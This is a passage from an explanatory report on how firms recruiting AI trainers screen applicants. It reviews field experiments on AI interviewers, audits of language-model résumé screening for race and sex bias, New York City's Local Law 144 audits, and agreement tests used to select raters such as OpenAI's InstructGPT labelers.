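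Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. Every applicant got an email saying they had passed the first stage. The next step for 667 of them was to click a link confirming their interest, and for 94 it was a Zoom interview with a person. The remaining 2,535 had to record answers to five set questions on a commercial platform. They had a minute to practice each answer and up to two minutes to give it, and nobody responded to what they said. About half recorded video, and the rest recorded only audio. The researchers also varied whether applicants expected AI or people to judge the recordings.

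The third team studied micro1's AI interviewer in *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025). Two of the team's four members, Ansari and Yazdani, list micro1 as an affiliation. The software adapts its questions during the interview, which takes 30 to 40 minutes. It then rates the applicant in each skill as not familiar, junior, mid-level or senior, and recruiters receive these ratings with the video and transcript.

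The 2025 version of the paper describes one experiment, and a 2026 revision adds another, labeled Experiment 1. In Experiment 1, 4,323 people applied for four kinds of engineering job. The researchers compared candidates who had all finished the AI interview, but recruiters saw the resulting report for only some of them. In Experiment 2, the original one, 34,493 people applied for one junior programming job. micro1 invited 25,536 of them to the AI interview, and the other 8,957 went through a conventional process in which software scored their résumés and recruiters picked from the results.

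### Who drops out

In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, 85 percent of applicants clicked the link, 68 percent did the Zoom interview and 40 percent finished the recorded one. Compared with the link, the live interview reduced continuation by 20 percent and the recorded interview reduced it by 53 percent. Completion was even lower in micro1's Experiment 2, where roughly 6,400 applicants finished, about 25 percent of those invited.

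Strong applicants left at much the same rate as others, so those who left were not just the weak applicants an employer might be glad to lose. Avery and colleagues found that, of the applicants with résumé scores in the top tenth, 92 percent clicked the link and 44 percent finished the recording.

The recorded interview also deterred women more than men. Women completed it 5.1 percentage points less often, although they were about as likely as men to click the link. The people who completed it were about 5 points more male as a group than those who clicked. Both the change in the gender gap and the change in the group's makeup narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The Zoom group was too small to show whether live interviews have the same effect. Avery and colleagues found no similar pattern by race.

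At micro1, women were 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out. People with more experience were also slightly more likely to leave, and those with a bachelor's degree or a high résumé score were slightly less likely. But together, the traits that Aka and colleagues could observe explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who finished. Résumés would therefore be of almost no use to a company that wanted to correct for dropout by giving some of the remaining people more weight.

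People who finished the AI interview were, however, more likely to show a new job on LinkedIn five months later. The researchers found one for 16 percent of those who had not finished, 21 percent of those who had finished and failed, and 23 percent of those who had passed. The gap between not finishing and finishing was larger than the gap between failing and passing. The 2025 version attributes this to motivation. The revision also allows that finishers may be more willing to put up with a burdensome application. They may also update their profiles more often.

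A data company with the same dropout rate could shift its pool before scoring any interviews. If 25 percent finish, and finishing has a correlation of just 0.1 with a taste for formality, the covariance formula gives a shift of 0.17 standard deviations in the pool's average taste for formality. Nobody has measured that correlation, and it could be zero.

### Why they leave

The recording format seems to affect whether applicants finish more than the use of AI to judge their answers. Applicants who expected AI to judge their recording were 3 percentage points less likely to finish than those who expected a person, a difference small enough to be chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered the completion rate by 6 percentage points.

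To find out what put people off, Avery and colleagues showed a hypothetical invitation to 606 people with suitable skills. Those invited to a recorded interview guessed that 35 percent of applicants had received the same invitation, compared with 21 percent among those invited to a live one. They also rated the process as less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 rather than 7.8. Both beliefs predicted a lower stated willingness to take part, but discomfort with technology did not clearly predict it. It makes sense that low-cost interviews discourage applicants, since an invitation means little if the employer can interview everybody.

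Other evidence suggests that AI itself can deter people at an earlier stage. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, people were about a quarter less likely to take part when they learned that AI would match them with employers than when they expected a human to do it. They were deciding whether to take part at all, whereas the applicants in the recorded interviews had already applied and received encouraging news.

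The Philippine applicants were much less resistant. When Jabarian and Henkel offered a choice of interviewer, 78 percent of those who chose picked the voice agent. Convenience may explain much of this preference, because the agent was available immediately. In the group that had to talk to the agent, 5 percent of interviews ended because the applicant refused to continue with an AI, and another 7 percent failed for technical reasons.

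Letting applicants choose their interviewer also sorts them by ability. Those who picked the agent later averaged 3.14 out of 6 on the language test, compared with 3.37 for those who picked a human, and they also scored lower on reasoning. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* uses data from the same experiment to model what happens if employers notice this. In the model, once a firm treats the choice as information about ability, weaker applicants do worse than they would if the firm assigned interviewers at random. A data company that offered a choice to reduce dropout could therefore introduce another hidden form of selection.

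### Whether the selected people did better

In micro1's Experiment 2, recruiters sent 35 finalists from each process to a human interviewer who did not know which process they had come through. Nineteen of the AI group passed (54 percent), compared with 12 of the conventional group (34 percent). The difference of 20 points has a standard error of 12, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43. These figures do not support the 5 percent significance level marked in the 2025 version, and a permutation test in the revision gives a p-value of 0.149. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics raises the estimate to 26 points, also with a standard error of 12.

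The conventional process was also a fairly weak baseline. It relied on a keyword-based résumé score, on which about one applicant in eight tied for the highest mark. The AI process also had more applicants to choose from, although Aka and colleagues calculate in the revision that this could account for at most about 4.5 of the 20 points.

Experiment 1 provides stronger evidence, with a similar gain of about 20 points among 140 finalists. The standard error would be about 8 points if the two groups were equal in size. More importantly, everyone compared had finished the AI interview, so dropout cannot explain the gain. The report itself seems to have helped recruiters pick people who would impress the next interviewer.

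It also led to a different kind of shortlist. Aka and colleagues ranked the people who finished in Experiment 2 by résumé score and again by AI score. The third of candidates who rose most under the AI ranking averaged 24 years old with 2.7 years of experience, while the third who fell most averaged 27 with 5.6 years. This may be partly because people exaggerate on their résumés. Of those who finished, 21 percent claimed at least one required skill in which the software rated them "not familiar", though some of them may have known the skill but explained it badly.

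Jabarian and Henkel's much larger experiment produced smaller but more precise effect estimates. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that the main estimates compare the 53,660 applications that the firm assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer. They exclude the group that could choose between the two.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
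| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after one month, among those who started | 82.0% | 81.9% |

The first three rows show relative gains of 12, 18 and 17 percent. The last row, calculated from the paper's counts, shows that the retention gain came from more people starting work, since those who started were no more likely to stay. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6 percent retention gain among people who had started work, but in the paper that figure applies to everyone who had accepted an offer, including those who never showed up.

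Half of the voice agent's interviews reached at least 10 topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews, which more often ended early because an applicant seemed unsuitable. Recruiters also scored the agent's interviews higher, mainly by giving more middle scores and fewer low ones. Yet the applicants the agent interviewed did no better on the tests, and slightly worse in language. The extra offers could reflect better information about applicants, as Jabarian and Henkel argue. But recruiters scored their own conversations in one group and recordings of the agent's interviews in the other, which may also have affected the scores.

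The agent did not clearly save recruiters work at this stage. They needed about twice as long to review its interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. In a revision of the 2025 paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. The 2025 paper discloses that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment firm after the experiment.

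### When software scores the answers

Recruiters judged the interviews in the Philippine experiment. Avery and colleagues instead had both a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score the same 1,019 recorded interviews. In the AI tool, a language model extracts features from the interview transcript only, and a second model, trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews, uses them to score qualities such as communication, adaptability and composure.

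The researchers put the AI's and the recruiters' scores on a common scale, so each score reflects an applicant's standing relative to the other applicants. The AI scored women 0.19 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did, underrepresented minorities (mainly Black and Hispanic applicants) 0.21 higher, and men 0.15 lower.

These modest differences had a large effect on the shortlists. Men made up 59 percent of the people with scores, 63 percent of the recruiters' top quarter and 48 percent of the AI's. Those shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.85 for women under the recruiters and about 0.64 for men under the AI. Only the AI's shortlist would raise concern under the four-fifths rule. If a company loses women when it asks for a recording, scoring the recordings with software could therefore offset that loss.

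The AI's ranking may also have been more accurate. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job a year later, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. The difference between the two is only marginally significant when both are in the same analysis, and the AI score explained 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job. Many things besides talent affect that outcome, including how other employers treat women and minorities.

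### Why the results seem to disagree

Automated interviews drove away most applicants in two of the experiments, while most applicants in the third preferred them. The experiments compared automated interviews with different alternatives, which explains much of the conflict.

| Experiment | Automated step | Alternative | Who judged the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | Phone conversation with a voice agent | Similar interview by a person | Human recruiters |
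| Avery and colleagues | Recorded answers to set questions | Clicking a link, or a Zoom interview | AI and human recruiters separately |
| Aka and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Report on a finished AI interview | Résumé-based selection from people who had also finished | Software, then human recruiters |
| Aka and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Video conversation with software | No interview at this stage | Software, then human recruiters |

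All of Jabarian and Henkel's applicants faced an interview, so their results show what changes when software asks the questions. But most of micro1's dropout may have little to do with AI. Applying on LinkedIn takes a few minutes, and many applicants would probably also decline a 40-minute interview with a person. The best evidence on format is the 28-point gap between Zoom and recorded interviews, but the Zoom group had only 94 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 38 points.

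The type of interview matters too. The voice agent replied to people and took their questions, which the recording platform did not do. For customer service applicants, a phone call is also a sample of the job. The agent told them at the start that a human would make the decision, but AI judging had only a small effect in the recorded interviews, which suggests this reassurance was not the main reason they stayed.

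The gains differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. micro1's 20-point gain is a difference in pass rates among a few dozen finalists, while the 1-point rise in offers in the Philippines applies to everyone who entered the process. The relative gains are 58 percent for micro1 and 12 percent for the Philippines, and the wide interval around micro1's estimate easily includes 12 percent.

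### Errors in speech recognition

Interview software usually converts speech into text first, so a mistake at this step can affect every later one. Jabarian and Henkel list background noise, speaking speed and accent among the difficulties for a voice agent.

Tests outside hiring show that speech recognition makes more errors for some groups than for others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large technology companies on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for White speakers. *Careless Whisper* (2024), also led by Koenecke, found that OpenAI's Whisper system invented phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of transcripts, and did so more often for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. Newer systems make fewer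 errors, so these rates are a poor guide to current interview software, but they show that good average accuracy can hide problems for particular groups.

None of the three hiring experiments was designed to measure transcription errors, and they differ in how easily a person could have caught one. The Philippine recruiters had the audio as well as the transcript. The AI tool in the experiment by Avery and colleagues had only the transcript, so it scored any misheard word as if the applicant had said it. Minority applicants might have scored higher with perfect transcripts, even though the tool already ranked them higher than recruiters did.

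An outside expert checked the skill ratings that micro1's interview software gave 60 people and agreed with 96 percent of the ratings. But the expert worked from transcripts, so if the software had transcribed an answer incorrectly, both assessments would have been based on the same error.

These errors could matter a lot in recruiting AI trainers, because Mercor usually interviews its international applicants in English. If a screen transcribed some accents less accurately than others, it would change the mix of nationalities among raters, even if it scored the transcripts perfectly.

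### What carries over to AI trainers

The evidence on dropout is the most relevant, because micro1 uses this kind of interview to choose experts for AI work. The dropout rate may be different for these experts. Someone who expects high pay may be more willing to spend 40 minutes on an interview, while someone who already has a good job may be less willing. But the experiments give strong reason to expect that many candidates will drop out when faced with a long automated interview, before any are rejected on their scores, and that their résumés will show little about how they differ from those who stay.

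The gains in accuracy are less certain to carry over. Aka and colleagues used past micro1 applications to test how well a model could predict who would pass the final interview, with and without the AI's ratings. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model would rank a randomly chosen person who passed above a randomly chosen person who failed. Adding the ratings raised this from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior roles and from 0.78 to 0.86 for the rest. The interview added most where résumés were least informative, and the researchers expect smaller gains for senior or specialized roles. Data companies often want people for such roles, including experienced lawyers and doctors. Jabarian also cautioned to Chicago Booth that current voice agents are probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

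Human involvement also differs. People reviewed the interviews in the Philippines and made the final selections at micro1, whereas Mercor describes its AI interview as its only method of screening candidates. The success of software that collects answers for human recruiters is therefore limited support for software that also scores the answers.

The three experiments measured whether people passed the next interview, started a job, stayed for a month or found work elsewhere. None of the researchers asked the selected people to compare two chatbot answers or write a demonstration, and none recorded the values of those who dropped out. The results therefore don't show whether an applicant who speaks well, starts on time and stays for months would rate answers carefully, or which note about the barking dog they would prefer.

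## What audits of automated résumé scoring find

Researchers can test résumé scoring with invented applicants, whereas testing an interview requires real ones. They can give software two résumés that differ in a single detail and repeat the comparison thousands of times. Résumé scoring is therefore probably the most thoroughly tested step in screening, although most tests cover only race and sex.

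### How a paired-résumé audit works

The audit method comes from experiments on human employers. For a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names typical of White Americans received 50 percent more callbacks than those with names typical of Black Americans. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points.

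Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used language models in place of employers. They collected about 6,000 advertisements for entry-level jobs at large US companies and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans.

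The researchers then sent each of the 14 models one profile at a time, together with the advertisement. They told every model, in the same words, to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screen. They also set each model to give its most probable answer, which limits random variation.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. In 953 of those, only the White-named applicant got a yes, and in the other 443 only the Black-named applicant did. If names had no influence, these pairs would split about evenly. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12 percent of all 24,024 pairs, so the yes rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White-named applicants.

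### Results for 14 models

GPT-3.5-turbo was the oldest model in the audit and the only one that clearly favored White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names and four showed no clear difference, though two of the nine results are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender differences favored women. In the table's six examples, a positive gap means the model favored White names or men, and the share of profiles advanced comes from the race test.

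| Model | Released | Profiles advanced | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (unclear) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

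Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and later brought models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this explanation. But GLM-5.1, the newest model they tested, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black names, and only one of the tested models was released before 2024. The explanation is still a guess because the researchers did not compare the same model before and after the training that might have caused the change.

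GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is larger in percentage points than the 1.6 points Kline, Rose and Walters found among employers, but far smaller in relative terms than the gap Bertrand and Mullainathan found in 2004. Because the model advanced 91 percent of profiles, White-named applicants were only about 2 percent more likely to advance than Black-named ones, compared with 50 percent in the 2004 study. If equal numbers of both groups applied, 50.6 percent of those selected would be White.

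The same gap matters more when few people pass. Claude 3 Haiku advanced about a quarter of the profiles, so its 5.8-point gap would turn an evenly split group of applicants into a pool that was 56 percent women. The impact ratio for men would be about 0.79, just below four-fifths. These pass rates need some caution, however, because GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, advanced 13 percent of profiles in the race test and 45 percent in the sex test with the same prompt.

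### Why audits disagree

Several earlier audits found that software favored White names. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan among them. That study tested retrieval, in which a model converts each document into a list of numbers and the software ranks résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job description. A model used this way doesn't answer questions about the applicant, and it may not have had the same training against bias as a chatbot. The difference between the 2024 and 2026 results could therefore come from the task as well as from newer models.

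Some audits use real résumés, which makes the test more realistic. But the résumés' owners also differ in education, experience and writing style, so the effect of a name is harder to isolate. Gao and colleagues make this criticism of a 2023 study that used résumés collected online and found no bias.

Small changes to the prompt may matter less than how a résumé reveals a person's race or sex. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, got similar results with three versions of their prompts. The models were generally worse at treating equally qualified people as equal when an award or a professional association stated their race or sex than when only a name suggested it.

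The form of answer requested also affects what an audit finds. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 invented résumés for 14 jobs in India, asking for judgments in six forms: yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave one résumé an average score of 72. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they instead added three preferred ones. When asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted all three versions every time.

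An audit that collects only yes-or-no answers, like the one by Gao and colleagues, could miss an effect of names on how applicants are ranked. Many companies have far more acceptable applicants than places, so the ranking determines who gets in.

Roy and colleagues tested résumé scores for caste bias. They added surnames associated with India's officially disadvantaged castes and tribes to some résumés and other surnames to the rest. They found no significant difference overall, but individual scores varied a lot. After the researchers removed two qualifications from one résumé, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Nadar was in the disadvantaged group, but in other cases surnames from that group received the higher score.

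### Equal treatment and useful scores

An audit has to test *validity* as well as bias, because a program that tossed a coin for each applicant would favor no race or sex but would be useless for hiring. Validity here means whether the score tracks people's qualifications. It is hard to test with real applicants because recruiters often disagree about who is better.

Castleman and colleagues avoided such disputes by building résumé pairs with a definite right answer. A language model extracted the required and preferred qualifications from each of 186 job descriptions and wrote a résumé that met exactly the requirements. It then made weaker versions by removing one to three requirements and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications. The stronger candidate in each pair therefore had every qualification the weaker one had, plus at least one more. Two models wrote the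 résumés, since a model may favor its own writing.

Nine models then compared the candidates and could decline to choose. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger one in 87 or 93 percent of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 did so in 83 or 90 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B in 44 or 50 percent. With three differences, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 99 percent.

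Accuracy alone can mislead because it doesn't distinguish between declining to choose and picking the weaker candidate. Averaged over all the pairs, Llama 3.3 70B was less accurate than Llama 3.1 8B, but it picked the weaker candidate in about 2 percent of pairs, compared with about 18 percent for the smaller model. Declining does little harm if a person then reads both résumés, but if the software treats the candidates as tied and breaks the tie arbitrarily, the stronger one can still lose.

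The opposite test used two résumés with equal qualifications, so the right response was to decline to choose. Most models declined less than 90 percent of the time when the résumés included signs of race or sex. Some models' explanations cited "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. When the résumés listed an award or association that identified the candidates' race and sex, models wrongly chose White men in 14 percent of comparisons and the other groups in an average of 24 percent. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups when it had to choose.

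A model can thus be good at spotting qualifications and still favor one group when candidates are equally qualified. It can also treat groups equally but respond to something irrelevant, such as the order of the résumés. Roy and colleagues found that all four of their models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time. Running every comparison in both orders would reveal this error but double the number of comparisons.

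With checklists, all four models reliably detected when the researchers added preferred qualifications, but they were worse at detecting when the researchers removed required ones. MiniMax-M3 detected 26 percent of the removals and DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87 percent.

These tests probably overstate the software's accuracy. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymized résumés that people had posted on Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points. Newer models are likely to do better. But even a perfect result would show only that a model can match a résumé to an advertisement. A data company needs to know whether the qualifications in the advertisement make someone a careful judge of chatbot answers, which these tests don't measure.

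### When a name changes the answer at random

Some hiring software summarizes a résumé for a recruiter or another model. Nghiem and colleagues generated nearly a million summaries to test whether the applicant's name affects them. They gave four models 1,073 invented résumés, each under eight names that signaled both a sex and one of four racial or ethnic groups. Three sentences of each summary had to report facts, and a fourth had to explain how well the applicant suited the job.

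The factual sentences stayed largely the same across names. The fourth sentence varied more, and the largest changes were concentrated in a minority of cases. For one chief executive's résumé, Llama described an "ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's, but "staff management" when it was a Black man's.

To test whether such wording matters, the researchers had two models rate each applicant's fit from 1 to 10 based on summaries written by Gemma. They set a pass mark of 6 and counted how often one of two names passed while the other failed.

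| What the judging model read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the sentence about fit | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The sentence about fit made decisions less stable, but much of the effect disappeared when the judge also read the facts. When the judges read the original résumés, some groups consistently scored higher. With only the sentence about fit, GPT-4o-mini did not consistently favor any group, even though more individual decisions changed. Comparing group averages would not have shown these changes.

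Many of the unusually large changes in wording that followed a change of name may have little to do with race or sex. In 72 to 88 percent of these cases, the wording was also unstable when the name stayed the same. A company could therefore find most of them by running the software twice on the same résumé, without knowing anyone's race. The judges in this experiment were models, and recruiters might react differently to the wording.

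The audit by Gao and colleagues shows a similar pattern. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did. But it favored the White name in 871 of these pairs and the Black name in 904, so the race gap almost disappeared.

This distinction matters for AI training because a small but consistent preference can shift the pool of raters. By the covariance formula, random errors make a screen worse at finding good raters but don't push the pool's views in any direction, though an arbitrary rejection is still unfair to the applicant.

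### Real applicants differ in more than their names

Paired audits change only the name on a résumé. Real women and men also differ in their past jobs, their hours and how they describe themselves, and software can respond to any of these.

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) examined 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there search a database that hides candidates' names, photos and sex, and they can look at a list of software-recommended candidates before they start. The recommended lists were less balanced by gender than the lists recruiters made on their own. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates. Recruiters chose when to use the software, often based on the job's difficulty or industry, so this was not a randomized experiment.

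These results suggest that a data company should measure its whole screening process as well as testing the software with invented names. The company cannot assume from them that a human reviewer will correct the software.

### What New York City's audits compute

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a measurement of this kind for software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software every year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

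*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, explains how auditors calculate impact ratios for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If the software selects people, auditors start with the share of each group that it selects. If it gives scores, they start with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the four-fifths rule is only a guide that federal agencies use to spot possible discrimination.

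An impact ratio calculated at the median score can miss a larger disparity among the people an employer picks. For example, two groups of equal size might have normally distributed scores with the same spread, but with one group's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The impact ratio at the median is then 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, the ratio falls to 0.70.

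Missing data can also hide a gap. In a hypothetical audit, 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women pass, so the women's pass rate is 0.90 times the men's. Another 200 applicants do not state their sex, and only 20 of them pass. If all 200 were women, the true ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits and concluded that the software could often violate the four-fifths rule when such missing data was taken into account.

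### Few published audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough to fall under the law, so two companies could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Some employers may use no such software, and others may have hidden the report deep in their websites. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report breaks the law.

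Published results are also likely to be better than typical ones. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have reason to withhold a poor result, since it could become evidence in a lawsuit.

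The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, 75 percent never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

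The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. This is a serious weakness because applicants often can't tell that software rejected them.

### The Workday case, European rules and contractors

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose more than a published summary contains. The best-known US case concerns Workday, whose software helps employers handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In June 2026 a federal judge allowed claims under California law to continue because Workday is based there, Law360 reports in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

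The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want to represent other applicants in nationwide classes that Workday says would include millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's two November 10 filings opposing group treatment. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each customer configures the tools differently and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age claim. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that the hearing on whether to break up the group in the age claim is on March 9, 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

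Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that the European Union's AI Act classes software used "to evaluate candidates" in recruitment as high-risk. The resulting duties go further than publishing a ratio once a year. Gao and colleagues summarize them as assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements and continuing to monitor it.

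People who train AI often work as contractors, and it is less clear how far these laws protect them. Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies, and it covers remote jobs mainly if they are tied to an office in New York City. A data company could argue that it is buying services rather than hiring employees. An applicant could reply that the company acts like an agency, because it selects people and assigns them to clients' projects. The European wording refers to the selection of "natural persons", which does not by itself exclude contractors.

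A data company would have more trouble using Workday's main defense. Mercor and micro1 build their own interview software and use it to choose their own workers, so neither could easily blame a customer for how it used the results.

### Traits outside the audits

Even audits that fully comply with Local Law 144 can leave out many traits that could affect training data, because the law requires figures only for sex and for race or ethnicity. According to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite, industry lobbying helped keep age, disability and pregnancy outside the law's focus.

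Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, built an audit that goes beyond legal requirements by also covering age, disability, place of residence and language. They demonstrated it with 100 invented candidates and five jobs. Changes in scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the limits they had set, but two measures of the ranking gave borderline results. One of these results also occurred in the neutral version, which had no demographic change, so it may reflect an unstable ranking rather than bias.

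None of these audits tests how software treats applicants' political views, religion, dialect or working style. These traits may affect what a model learns more than race or sex does, because a rater's opinions and habits directly shape their judgments, while race and sex affect the training data only if they correlate with different judgments. Dialect could matter particularly for demonstrations, because a model imitates the demonstrator's words.

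Mercor advises applicants to include measurable outcomes in their profiles. Suppose two mediators have the same race, sex and experience, but one writes "resolved 40 disputes a year" and the other writes "helped neighbors get along again". If the software consistently scores the first style higher, the selected pool will contain more people who write that way. As raters, they may also prefer a brisker note about a barking dog, but an audit by race and sex could find no disparity.

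## Choosing raters by whether they agree

Résumé scores and interviews affect the mix of opinions among raters only indirectly, when the traits they select for happen to go along with certain opinions. An agreement screen selects raters directly by how often their judgments match a chosen standard. Companies mainly want to keep out people who are careless or have misunderstood the task, but the screen can also exclude a careful person whose values differ from the standard.

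### What a 20-item test selects for

Suppose a company shows applicants 20 pairs of notes about a barking dog and admits those who agree with its researchers on at least 15. If an applicant has the same chance p of agreeing on each pair, the probability of passing is the sum of the chances of exactly 15, 16 and so on up to 20 agreements:

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k from 15 to 20

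Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k pairs out of 20. An applicant who agrees 80 percent of the time passes with probability 0.80, and one who agrees 65 percent of the time passes with probability 0.25. If half the applicants are of each kind, the selected pool will be about 77 percent the first kind and 23 percent the second. The impact ratio is 0.31, although the two kinds differ on only three pairs in 20.

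Two applicants can each agree with the researchers 65 percent of the time for different reasons, and the score does not distinguish them. One might read every note carefully and agree 95 percent of the time on the ten pairs where one note is plainly worse, perhaps because it threatens the neighbor, but only 35 percent of the time on the ten pairs that differ in tone, because they prefer formal notes. The other shares the researchers' taste and would agree on 80 percent of the pairs if they read them all, but guesses on half without reading. Both average 13 out of 20. The careful applicant is less likely to pass, with a probability of about 0.18, because their score varies less and so is less likely to reach the passing mark by luck.

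A longer test makes the filter stronger. With 100 pairs and a pass mark of 75, the people who agree 80 percent of the time pass with probability 0.91 and the others with probability 0.02, so the first group makes up about 98 percent of the pool. The company is better protected against guessing, but it has also excluded nearly everyone who prefers formal notes.

### OpenAI's test for InstructGPT labelers

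OpenAI used demonstrations, a reward model and the judgments of hired labelers to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they chose about 40 contractors from Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. They assessed applicants on four criteria, looking for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful outputs.

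| Criterion | How OpenAI assessed it | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive text | Agreement with researchers about which texts could provoke strong negative feelings | 75% |
| Ranking answers | Agreement with researchers about the quality of several answers to a prompt | 75% |
| Writing sensitive answers | Researchers' average rating of the applicant's answers to delicate prompts | 6 out of 7 |
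| Familiarity with different groups | Applicants' own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | None |

The cutoffs were soft because the researchers made the final choice subjectively, from anonymized results. Three of the criteria measured applicants against the researchers' own judgment. "Sensitive" text included political and judgmental remarks, and thoughtful people from different countries can disagree about which of those are offensive. People who ignored or misread the instructions would also have scored low, and the published criteria give no way to tell them apart from people who understood the task but disagreed with the researchers.

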